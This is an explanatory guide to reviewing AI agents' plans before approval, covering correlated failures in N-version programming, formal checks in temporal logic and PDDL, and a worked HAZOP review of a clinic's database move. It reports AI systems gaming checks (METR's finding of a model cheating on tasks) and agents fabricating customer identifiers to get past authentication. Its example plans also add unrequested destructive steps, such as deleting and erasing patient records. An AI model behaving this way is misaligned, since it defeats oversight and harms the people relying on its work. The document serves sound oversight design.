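Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California failed on all of those and 613 others. If failures at those rates had been unrelated, they would have coincided less than once in the million cases. The correlation between the two is about 0.59, a little above the figure in the example. This pair is extreme, and many others never failed together.

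About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university doesn't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem were harder than others, and they didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what was done in it.

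Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems, using the same specification and another million random cases. According to Shape of Code, coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and the 48 that passed an acceptance test went on to the main trial. Shape of Code compares the number of cases on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if their failures were unrelated:

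| Programs | Expected if unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI systems' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they still did so about 70 times as often as chance would predict. The observed number of shared failures is almost identical in all three languages, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in each. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is especially hard or ambiguous. This conflicts with Knight and Leveson's view of the same specification, although a passage can be clear to its writers and still mislead most of its readers.

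Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131, about a third as many. But if the failures had been unrelated, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

Writing an intent statement differs from writing a program, so these rates don't apply directly. One advantage of statements is that their authors don't have to vote. If only one of three drafts mentions the laboratory's machines, a majority vote would drop the point, but a person who compares the drafts can ask the laboratory about it. A constraint is then lost only if every author misses it, which is the case the formula describes for two authors.

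### Making a second author's mistakes different

If different authors misread the same unclear passage, giving the same request to another model may not help much. For example, if the hospital's request doesn't say whether a "record" includes unsigned laboratory results, two models may well make the same guess, and their agreement will then look like evidence that the guess is right.

Knight and Leveson describe two earlier projects that tried to vary the specification itself. In one, a single person wrote three specifications in three different specification languages, and Knight and Leveson comment that "independence was syntactic only". Asking one model to write the intent statement as a list, then as a table and then in formal logic would have the same weakness. In the other project, two specifications were written independently, and comparing them mathematically exposed faults in them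 before anyone started programming.

The hospital could copy the second project by giving its authors different information. One AI system could work from the managers' request and another from the operating manuals of the laboratory and the pharmacy. The second would be much more likely to mention machines that write results at night. Ron and colleagues' findings about ambiguity imply that this would lower the correlation for intent statements, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

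When two drafts contradict each other, work should stop until a person settles the point. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. The hospital should likewise hold back its request for a plan until somebody has decided what counts as a record.

### What to leave to people, and who should go first

An AI system can draft most of the words in a statement, but some entries record a decision or a fact that only certain people can supply. For the hospital, the work might divide like this:

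| Part | Who decides or confirms it | What an AI system can add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and priorities | The managers who commissioned the move | Questions about vague words and conflicts between aims |
| Requirements | The managers, with the staff who use the records | Wording that somebody can check, and cases that it might not cover |
| Constraints | The wards, the pharmacy and whoever handles legal duties | Candidates drawn from regulations and from accidents elsewhere |
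| Limits of authority | The owner of each system | A list of systems that the move might touch |
| Assumptions | The people whose work each assumption describes | Claims to put to those people |

A priority proposed by an AI system is a suggestion about someone else's values, however sensible it sounds. The system also can't grant access to the pharmacy's data.

People who read an AI system's draft before writing their own may spend their time improving its sentences and never ask what it left out. Some evidence comes from *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the tool's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

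So committing first makes people more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. The same radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. The study was small, and reading an X-ray is a narrower task than deciding what a hospital needs. But on balance it supports having people write their own version first, even if it runs to only half a page, and then asking the AI system what is missing. To guard against stubbornness, whoever rejects a suggestion could write down the reason. "The laboratory confirmed that its machines are off at night" is a reason that someone else can check. (People may also change their criteria once they see a plan, sometimes for good reasons.)

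### How much should the planner see?

The planner has to see the goal, or it can't plan. It should probably see most of the statement, since a plan is unlikely to respect a constraint the planner hasn't been told about. But a capable planner may aim at the checks instead of the purpose behind them.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a severe form of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. Its estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, but a more than twentyfold difference shows how much passing a check can differ from doing the work. The model was carrying out tasks, not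 writing plans for approval, so the size of the effect may be quite different for plans.

The main argument for withholding some checks is that a planner given them could pass without meeting the requirement. Suppose the hospital's reviewers intend to trace one laboratory result, written at 02:00, through every step of the plan. A planner given this check could add a step that copies new results at 02:05. The plan would pass, but a result written at 04:00 would still disappear. If the reviewers give the planner only the requirement that every record entered up to 06:00 must be in the new system, the easiest way to be sure of passing is to meet it.

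Withholding information from the planner has several drawbacks. A planner that doesn't know about a constraint will break it by accident, and reviewers will waste time rejecting a plan that one more sentence would have fixed. Withholding the limits of its authority would be worse, since AISI named missing instructions about internet use as a possible cause of one model's unsanctioned actions. Withholding facts is also risky because the models in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues often invented missing information. Hidden checks also get less scrutiny, so mistakes in them may go unnoticed for longer.

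Most of these objections apply to hiding requirements and are much weaker against hiding the cases that reviewers use to test them. Knight and Leveson's students had the full specification and 15 worked examples, but each program then had to pass 200 cases that its author hadn't seen. The hospital could likewise give its planner every goal, requirement, constraint, limit and confirmed fact, but withhold a few records for reviewers to trace, such as a result from 02:00, a patient admitted at 23:30 and a scanned letter.

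Withheld cases don't catch everything. All 27 of the students' programs passed their 200 cases, and Knight and Leveson still found 45 faults in them. Telling the planner why its plan failed also reveals the case, and the next version may deal with that case alone. The reviewers then need a new case that tests the same requirement, such as a result from 04:00.

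## How far can the check be done by machine?

A reviewer can follow one 02:00 laboratory result through a plan in a few minutes, but nobody has time to follow every result that might arrive during the night. A program could check every step of the plan against every rule, provided that somebody has written both in a form it can process. Specialists in formal verification, the use of mathematical methods to prove what a system will or won't do, write the question like this:

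π ⊨ φ

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents. It uses the notation π ⊨ φ to mean that the plan π satisfies φ, a property it should have. Computers are very good at deciding whether a precisely written plan has a precisely written property. Most of the difficulty is in writing the property correctly and in getting a safe and useful plan after the first one fails.

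### One rule in temporal logic

Suppose the hospital's plan uses a script to read patient records from the old database, and the intent statement contains the rule "authentication must precede data access". Ordinary logic has no simple way to express "precede", so temporal logic adds operators for time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the main language for properties of agents' plans, includes these three:

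- **G p** means that p holds at every step.
- **F p** means that p holds at some step, now or later.
- **p U q** means that p holds at every step until q does, and that q does eventually hold.

With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies", a careless translation of the rule would be:

F login ∧ F access

This requires the script to log in at some point and to read the records at some point. A script that reads the records first and logs in afterwards does both, so the formula accepts exactly what the rule was meant to forbid. This formula rejects the wrong order:

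¬access U login

Now the script may not read anything until it has logged in. But the formula places no limits on what happens after the login, so the script could log in, log out and then read the records. Dantas and colleagues give a version that closes this gap:

G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

The term *auth* stands for the state of being logged in, instead of the act of logging in. The formula forbids reading at any step where the script isn't logged in. The three formulas treat four short (constructed) plans as follows:

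| Plan | F login ∧ F access | ¬access U login | G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in, read | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Read, log in | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Log in, log out, read | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Do nothing | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

A plan that does nothing satisfies the best of the three formulas, just as it would satisfy a list of prohibitions. So the hospital also needs a formula that requires the records to arrive.

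The meaning of *auth* matters as much as the operators. If a programmer uses it to mean the act of logging in, the third formula will reject almost every good plan, because the script would have to log in and read in the same step. The formula looks the same whichever meaning the programmer chooses, so *auth* needs a written definition, just as "record" did.

### Describing what each action does

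A program can't determine from the words "copy the database" what will be different afterwards. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for automated planning software, can specify this. A *domain* file lists the facts that can be true or false and each action's preconditions and effects. A *problem* file lists the objects involved, the starting state and the goal. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

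In the hospital's domain file, the action "read records" could have the precondition "the script is logged in" and the effect "the copy contains the records". A validator would then step through the plan and stop at any attempt to read records while the script is not logged in. The effects are claims about the world, so they belong to W, the domain knowledge in Zave and Jackson's formula. If the file lists "no new data arrive" as an effect of "close the ward application", the validator will accept the plan that loses the laboratory's results.

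Checking a fixed list of steps takes very little time, but checking a plan takes much longer when it has branches or the world can respond in several ways. A *model checker*, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a system, may then have to examine a huge number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and each further fact doubles the number. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems that verify agents' plans in this way handle between 5 and 30 actions.

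Simpler structural checks can be automated further. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks fixed diagrams of an agent's workflow and takes less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows its developers tested, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. A program can catch a missing approval step that a tired reviewer might overlook.

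A plan awaiting approval suits this kind of checking because the whole plan exists before anyone acts. Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. A program that monitors them can check only the next step or the next few, because the agent hasn't chosen the rest yet.

### How well do AI systems plan under explicit rules?

Checking would matter less if planners reliably obeyed clear rules. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using a program that generates planning puzzles, adds constraints and translates the result into English. In one puzzle, an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of rooms, which takes four actions without constraints. The constraints are that a green door must stay locked, that the agent must visit room 1 at some point, and that a purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later. The shortest plan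 that satisfies them has 14 actions.

OpenAI's o3 produced an invalid plan for this puzzle, in which the agent picks up the box without facing it. A plan from DeepSeek's R1 reached a red ball but ignored the constraint about the box. Performance fell steeply as the number of constraints rose. These are o3's results in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks, with 30 problems at each level:

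| Constraints | Problems for which o3 found a shortest valid plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

A hospital doesn't need the shortest possible plan, but with ten constraints most models usually failed to find any valid plan. The generator picks constraints that make the solution longer, so the drop in performance reflects longer plans as well as more constraints. All the models, including GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Still, the results fit the high rate of broken constraints that Sun and colleagues found.

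The automatic check worked well in this test because Mantenoglou and colleagues started with formal puzzles and generated the English from them, so the program had an exact description of the actions and constraints from the beginning. A hospital starts with an English description and has to translate it into a formal one.

### Correct grammar, wrong meaning

Dantas and colleagues call the translation from ordinary language the bottleneck of the process. Their main evidence is Planetarium, a benchmark that asks models to turn written descriptions into PDDL problems. Given no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote grammatically valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but got the meaning right in only 24.8%. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2%. A program judged the meaning by testing whether each translation was equivalent to a correct one.

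A validator would have accepted nearly all of GPT-4o's files as input, but in about three-quarters of cases it would have checked plans against the wrong problem. In those cases, a pass would have been very little evidence that the plan solved the intended problem.

For LTL, one translation tool got 44.4% of formulas right without help and 86.11% when users could clear up ambiguities. The LTL and PDDL benchmarks differ too much to show whether LTL is easier, but the improvement suggests that many errors come from unclear requests. Asking the person who wrote the rule what it means may help as much as using a better model.

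The low PDDL figures should be read with caution. Dantas and colleagues took them from an earlier survey, which drew on a single benchmark, and they are for GPT-4o, now an old model. The review rates its evidence with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. It rates this claim Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the review's nine main claims have that rating, and the other two are Moderate.

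Even these ratings may be too high. GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High before marking it down, and they tell stricter readers to lower every rating by one level. Only one person selected the 38 studies. When three of the researchers later repeated the search, they agreed on 11 relevant papers that the review had left out.

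It is still plausible that translations often go wrong, because a small change to a formula can reverse its meaning. Removing one "¬" from G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) gives G(auth ⇒ ¬access), which is about 94% identical as a string of characters but forbids the script from reading records whenever it *is* logged in.

### Letting people say which rules are strict

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, built a planning tool for people who don't know any logic. It works in these steps:

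1. The user writes constraints in ordinary language and labels each one hard or soft.
2. A language model translates the hard constraints into LTL, and the tool translates them back into English so that the user can accept or delete them.
3. Another model writes three plans.
4. A third translates each plan into the input language of a model checker, which lists the hard constraints that the plan breaks.
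5. A language model judges how well each plan meets the soft constraints, gives it one to five stars and explains the rating.
6. The user picks a plan and revises it or the constraints.

This arrangement fits an intent statement well because it keeps the strict method for rules that nobody may break and lets people write their constraints before they see a plan. The back-translation in step 2 also helps them catch errors, though it would miss some. "The script logs in and reads the records" is a fair English version of F login ∧ F access, but most readers would assume that the login comes first, which the formula doesn't require. A sample plan with the steps in the wrong order would expose the mistake more reliably.

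Lee and colleagues compared 36 of the translated rules with versions written by a researcher and report an average similarity of 83.12%. This score is based on how many characters differ, not on whether the meaning is right. Many of the differences were in the names of facts, such as *mom_external_battery_charger* instead of *mom_takes_battery_charger*. Such differences can look harmless, but a checker can miss a violation if the rule and the plan use different names for the same action. For example, if a rule forbids *copy_pharmacy_data* and the action appears in the plan as *export_pharmacy_data*, the checker will find no violation.

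Other errors changed the rule itself. One user required that the cook get a snack during the cooking. The translation dropped the condition about cooking, so a snack at any time would have satisfied the translated rule.

Twelve people each used the tool to plan a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. They each tried four versions in random order: one with both kinds of constraint, two with only one kind each, and one with neither. The table shows how the full version compared with the others. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least that large if the versions were equal.

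| Full version compared with | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Perceived quality of the plans | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | Higher (p = 0.0003) | Higher (p = 0.0052) | Higher (p = 0.0037) | Fewer (p < 0.0001) |
| Soft constraints only | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.0176) |
| Hard constraints only | Higher (p = 0.0074) | Higher (p = 0.0413) | No significant difference reported | More (p = 0.0008) |

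People clearly preferred having the labels to having no constraint types. The evidence for the model checker is weaker, since users rated the tool about as highly without it. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference. The ratings also measure what people thought of the plans, not how many rules the plans broke.

Six users were frustrated when the tool misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called a repeated miss "a deal breaker". Another user noticed that the judge had given five stars to a plan that broke hard rules. Each check of the hard rules took about three minutes, which discouraged users from experimenting.

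In a second study, Lee and colleagues asked six professionals, including an accountant and a construction superintendent, to plan something from their own work. The professionals relied mostly on hard constraints, such as budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft constraints blank. The hospital's staff might also leave them blank, in which case a reviewer should ask whether they have no preferences or just found them hard to put into words.

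### Blocking bad steps doesn't produce a good plan

An automatic check can stop an unsafe action and still leave the work undone. To measure this, researchers use the *safe success rate*:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule ÷ all tasks

Dantas and colleagues compared the share of unsafe actions that a safety system blocked with the share of tasks that agents completed both safely and correctly. They tested two openly available models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-Bench, in which agents carry out transactions for customers under written policies. The system blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system stopped agents from reaching an account, they often made up customer identifiers to get past authentication. The system blocked those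 attempts too, and the agents kept making up more until the task stalled.

This claim is also rated Very Low, because it rests on a single study of one kind of work and the figures have no confidence intervals. Both models are small, which may explain part of the poor result. Dantas and colleagues cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap, but on one of them an agent designed for safety narrowed it considerably.

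The outcome seems to depend on what happens after a violation. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the model choose a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task performance score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

For a plan awaiting approval, the equivalent is to send it back, identify the rule it broke, and check the whole of the next version, not just the step that failed. For example, the hospital's planner might replace a forbidden step that reads the pharmacy's data with one that guesses patients' medications. The new step accesses no forbidden system but could do more harm.

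### What can logic settle, and what needs evidence?

Not everything in an intent statement is the kind of claim that a plan can satisfy logically. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, draws a useful distinction for software that AI systems generate. He divides a specification into five parts: requirements (R), contracts (C), interfaces (I), tests (T) and operational objectives (O). A contract is a condition that must always hold, such as "the total is never negative", and an interface defines the form of the program's input and output. For a generated program A, he writes:

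A ⊨ (R, C, I)

Tests and objectives are left out of this formula on purpose. Passing a test is only evidence that a program is correct, and somebody has to measure an objective such as speed. Di Santi therefore describes acceptance of the whole specification as passing a named validation process, which is a weaker claim than correctness.

In Di Santi's experiment, an OpenAI model wrote ten programs for pricing orders and ten for deciding who may access what, and all 20 passed their tests. The tests for each pricing program included 1,000 random orders. If a program handles all 1,000 correctly, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar orders. The contracts could in principle have been proved for every possible order, but in this experiment they too were only tested. Di Santi himself says that the results do not prove correctness.

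Applied to the hospital's intent statement, the distinction gives this division:

| Part | What a program can settle | What needs evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the plan reaches a formal version of it | Whether that version covers what clinicians need |
| Requirement | Whether the plan delivers every record, if the listed facts are true | Whether records really open, which a trial transfer can show |
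| Hard constraint | Whether any step leaves a ward without allergy data | Whether the backup copy is fast enough for nurses to use |
| Soft constraint | Whether the planned closure exceeds four hours | Whether the reason for an extra hour is good enough |
| Limit of authority | Whether any step names a system that isn't on the list | Whether a step affects a system that it doesn't name |
| Assumption | Whether the plan contradicts a listed fact | Whether the fact is true |
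| Priority | Whether the plan follows the stated order in a conflict | Whether the order is right |

The entries in the middle column are worth automating because they are tedious, and people make mistakes when they check forty steps against ten rules. The entries in the right-hand column determine whether the result means anything. A language model can help with some of these, such as judging a reason for delay, but Di Santi warns against letting a model grade its own output or that of a similar model. He wants the check to use something that gives the same answer every time, such as a test run or a physical emulator. The hospital can run such a check for a trial transfer but not for a question about priorities.

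### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for checking by machine is *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed in 2024. It has three parts. A specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

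A proof can rule out failures that any amount of testing might miss. If the hospital's plan copied new data at 02:05, it would pass a test on a 02:00 result, but it couldn't be proved correct, because a proof has to cover a result written at any minute of the night. People also wouldn't need to trust the planner or understand how it works, because a small, simple program can check a proof, even though finding one may take great ingenuity. This matters more as AI systems come to write plans that no human could follow in detail. Reviewers could then spend their time on the specification and the world model.

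The main objection is that an error in either of those two parts can make the proof misleading. If the specification is F login ∧ F access, the verifier can correctly prove that a script meets it even though the script reads records without permission. The proof would be just as misleading if the world model contained the planner's false assumption about the ward application. In both cases, people could be less careful than in an ordinary review because the result is called a "proof". The problem is also worse for more ambitious projects, since it is much harder to model the staff of a hospital on a Saturday night than a database.

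Supporters of the approach can reply that every review depends on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down at least lets outsiders find the mistakes. They can also make the model's assumptions more cautious. For example, the model could allow new data to arrive from anywhere at any time unless somebody has shown otherwise, instead of assuming that the database is quiet after 22:00. The proof for the hospital's plan would then fail, which would point to the missing fact. During the move, a monitor could watch for events that the model had ruled out and return the wards to the old system if one occurred.

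This is a good reply, but a cautious model, one that allows almost anything to happen, will block many sound plans, and each fact added to let them through may itself be false. If the model has no term for something, such as unsigned laboratory results, no proof will cover it. So the approach looks strongest where people can describe the relevant world almost completely, as they often can for software and computer chips.

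The largest project based on these ideas has moved in that direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. One part was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow in which advanced AI would use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved so quickly that expanding the tools made more sense than paying for specialised AI systems to use them. It adds that its belief in the programme's vision hasn't changed.

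According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme now concentrates on an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents could produce formally verified work. One of its guiding questions is how to widen the range of systems that people can model formally and write safety specifications for. The first major application is cybersecurity. ARIA reports that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. If the toolkit succeeds, proofs about software may become practical for ordinary projects, and the hospital could have its copying script verified before the weekend, though it would still have to ask the laboratory when the laboratory's machines write to the database.

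## How does a review against the statement run, step by step?

Suppose a clinic wants to move its 40,000 patient records to a new database during one Sunday night, and asks an AI agent to plan the move. The reviewers first trace the statement's requirements to the plan's steps, and the steps back to the requirements. They then apply guide words to the requirements. They run an ordinary procedural HAZOP on the steps last, because they may send the plan back after the earlier checks, and any work on protecting its steps would then be wasted.

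### Writing the statement first

The practice manager writes the statement on Wednesday with a doctor and the technician who looks after the old database. The agent receives the statement and the request on Thursday.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | From 08:00 on Monday, staff can treat every patient from a complete and current record in the new database |
| Retention | The clinic keeps every record for eight years after the patient's last visit |
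| Allergies | Allergy data are never unreadable for more than 15 minutes, because a duty doctor prescribes by phone at night |
| Accuracy | The move corrupts at most 1 record in 10,000 |
| Reversal | Until noon on Monday, the clinic can go back to the old database |
| Limit of authority | The plan may read or change the old and new patient databases, and nothing else |
| Assumption | Nobody adds to the records between 22:00 on Sunday and 08:00 on Monday; the duty doctor confirms that she writes her night notes on paper |

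All 40,000 patients have visited within the last eight years, so the clinic has to keep every record. The accuracy entry allows four corrupted records in total. A note below the table defines a record as corrupted if its meaning to a reader has changed.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose planning component also writes the goal and the verification criteria, in the same file as the steps. The user can then approve the plan or ask for a revision. Tracing the steps to the goal in that file would only compare the planner's work with itself.

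### Tracing in both directions

The agent proposes seven steps. For each one, the reviewers look for the entry in the statement that it serves.

| Step | Entry that it serves |
|---|---|
| 1. At 22:00, close the old database to all users | Accuracy, since nothing changes during the copying |
| 2. Delete the records of patients who haven't visited for three years | None |
| 3. Copy the remaining records to the new database | Goal |
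| 4. Merge records that seem to belong to the same patient | None |
| 5. Compare 200 randomly chosen records with the originals | Accuracy |
| 6. At 03:30, open the new database to staff | Goal |
| 7. At 04:00, erase the old database | None |

Steps 2, 4 and 7 don't serve any goal in the statement. The planner may have noticed a need that the writers overlooked, but somebody has to justify each step before it stays in the plan. Merging records could combine two patients who share a name and date of birth, so that each is listed with the other's allergies, even though the step looks helpful and doesn't appear to break any rule.

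The reviewers then go through the statement and look for whatever secures each requirement.

| Requirement | What secures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Step 3, for the records that are left | Broken by step 2 |
| Allergies | Nothing | Broken by step 1, which closes the only copy for five and a half hours |
| Accuracy | Steps 3 and 5 | Not shown, because 200 records are too few |
| Reversal | The old database, if the plan leaves it alone | Broken by step 7, eight hours too early |
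| Limit of authority | Every step names only the two databases | Met on paper |

The clinic could satisfy the reversal entry without any step, by leaving the old database as it is. But if the old database has to close, satisfying the allergies entry requires a step that gives the duty doctor another way to look up allergies, and the plan doesn't have one.

A procedural HAZOP would have reversed one of these findings. Under the guide word NO, the team would have counted failing to erase the old database as a deviation, and might have recommended reminding the technician to erase it.

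Plans from coding agents often give reviewers little stated purpose to trace the steps back to. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) looked at plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often cover implementation steps, the files involved, and testing. It suggests that a plan file missing any of these is probably underspecified. Checking for them is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can carry out a plan, but a file could pass without mentioning what the work is for.

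The reviewers should record every row, including those without a problem. BSI calls this full recording, as opposed to recording by exception, in which the team notes only the problems. Full recording is cumbersome for a large HAZOP, but this statement has only a few requirements, and a later reader will want to know that somebody checked each one.

### What can 200 clean records show?

Step 5 looks like a sensible check. If a share p of the records is corrupted, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none of them is about:

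(1 − p)ⁿ

For a sample of 200, this gives:

| Corruption rate | Corrupted records out of 40,000 | Chance that all 200 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 37% |
| 1.5 in 100 | 600 | 5% |

A clean sample can't confirm that the move met the requirement. The sample will almost certainly be clean if the move just meets the requirement, but it will also be clean more than a third of the time if the move has corrupted 200 records, fifty times the limit. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample rules out only corruption rates above about 1.5%, or 600 records.

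To settle the question by sampling, the reviewers would need a sample large enough that, if even five records were corrupted, it would be unlikely to miss all five. The chance that a sample of n records misses all five is about (1 − n/40,000)⁵, which falls to 5% when n is about 18,000. At that size, it is simpler to have a program compare all 40,000.

Even a full comparison could mislead the reviewers if it used the old database as it stands after step 2. The deleted records would be missing from both databases, so the two would match. The program needs a list of the records from before the deletion.

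People readily trust a passed check too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers who struggled to review an agent's code treated test results as guarantees that it was correct. The practice manager could just as easily take "200 of 200 records match" as proof that the move had worked.

### Applying guide words to the requirements

Tracing shows which requirements the plan neglects. It is less good at revealing how a step that seems to serve a requirement might fail to do so, or what else the step might do. To look for these problems, the reviewers can apply HAZOP's guide words to the requirements instead of the steps. They look for planning faults rather than execution faults by asking how each deviation could happen *even if everybody follows the plan*.

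| Guide word and entry | What could happen if everybody follows the plan | What the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| AS WELL AS, goal | The new database also sends a reminder by text message to every patient it receives | Turn off automatic messages before the copying |
| OTHER THAN, accuracy | Allergy code 7 arrives unchanged, but it means penicillin in the old database and latex in the new one | A conversion table that a doctor has checked |
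| MORE, allergies | The new database opens on time, but the duty doctor has no password for it | Give her a password and try it before Sunday |
| PART OF, reversal | Staff go back to the old database at 11:00 and lose everything they entered that morning | A log of new entries, so that staff can enter them again |

AS WELL AS is the main guide word for finding side effects. No step mentions the clinic's messaging service, but the text messages would go through it, and it is outside the limit of authority, so the tracing table lists the limit as met only on paper. The guide word reminds reviewers to look for side effects, but somebody still has to ask the new database's supplier what happens when records arrive.

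OTHER THAN is the guide word for a substituted goal. In the accuracy row, the plan would deliver identical characters instead of an unchanged meaning, and a program that compared the characters would pass every record. The reviewers should also apply OTHER THAN to the whole goal and ask what goal the plan would serve better than the stated one. Deleting old records, merging duplicates and erasing the old database serve nothing in the statement, but all three would suit a clinic that wanted a small, tidy database by morning. They therefore probably come from a single misreading. The reviewers should correct that misreading, because a planner that only removes the three steps may find another way to tidy up.

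A line about what the clinic does *not* want might have prevented all three. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers who supervise coding agents state non-goals alongside goals to clarify a feature's scope. The clinic could add, "Reducing the number of records is not a goal."

Reviewers shouldn't work from a fixed list of deviations, because it would probably include "data lost" and "data late" but not an allergy code that changes its meaning. Primatech's *HAZOP Practices to Avoid* also criticises the use of such lists in ordinary HAZOPs.

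The reviewers should finish both the tracing and the guide words before they return the plan, so that the planner learns about all the faults at once. Most of the work on the requirements will also carry over to the next version, since the requirements stay the same when the steps change.

### A HAZOP of the revised plan

The agent returns a second version on Friday:

1. At 22:00, make the old database read-only, so that staff can still look things up in it.
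2. List all 40,000 records and store the list in the new database.
3. Turn off automatic messages in the new database.
4. Copy every record, converting the allergy codes with the table that a doctor has checked.
5. Compare every record with its original and with the list, and stop if more than four are missing or corrupted.
6. At 05:00, open the new database to staff and log each new entry.
7. Leave the old database unchanged until the practice manager decides, after noon on Monday, what to do with it.

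The reviewers trace this version in both directions, go through the guide words for the requirements again, and find nothing new. The list in step 2 goes into the new database because a file on somebody's laptop would be outside the plan's limits. The duty doctor has tried her new password, and it works.

The reviewers now have good reason to believe that the steps are right, so the steps can serve as the intent of an ordinary procedural HAZOP. Here is part of the worksheet:

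| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NO | The old database still accepts changes | The technician changes the setting on a test copy | A late entry may be missing from the new database | Try to edit a dummy record before going on |
| 4 | PART OF | The program copies only some of the records | The connection fails | The new database is incomplete | If the copying hasn't finished by 05:00, stay on the old database |
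| 5 | AFTER | The comparison finishes after staff start using the new database | The copying runs late, and the technician opens the new database on schedule | Staff treat patients from unchecked records | Only the practice manager may open it, after seeing the result |
| 6 | OTHER THAN | A computer connects to the supplier's demonstration database | An old setting | Staff enter Monday's notes in the wrong place | Open a known patient's record on every computer |

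The comparison in step 5 would reveal an incomplete copy. The reviewers still record the deviation, because BSI wants every hazard on the worksheet, even if a safeguard exists. BSI also advises the project manager to consider reconvening the team before anyone makes significant changes resulting from a HAZOP. In this case, the reviewers should trace the altered steps again. For example, a new rule that keeps staff on the old database after 05:00 affects the goal of having everyone on the new one by 08:00.

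### Approve, revise or reject

The reviewers should agree on the rules for their decision before they see the plan. These would suit the clinic:

| Decision | When to make it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The plan breaks no hard constraint, and there is evidence that it meets every requirement. Each step has a purpose. The right people have confirmed the assumptions, and the plan includes the HAZOP's actions | People may carry out this version and no other |
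| Revise | The plan fails on at least one of these points, and a different plan could put it right | The planner learns which entries the plan failed, and the reviewers check the whole of the next version |
| Reject | No plan could meet the statement in the time available, or new versions keep breaking the same hard constraint | Work stops, and the people who commissioned the plan decide whether to postpone the job or reconsider the statement |

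If nobody can show that the plan meets a requirement, the reviewers should treat the requirement as unmet. Otherwise the 200 clean records would be enough, since they show nothing wrong. A plan may miss a soft constraint if somebody with the authority to do so accepts the reason in writing. If the reviewers can't agree, they should record why, as BSI asks HAZOP teams to do.

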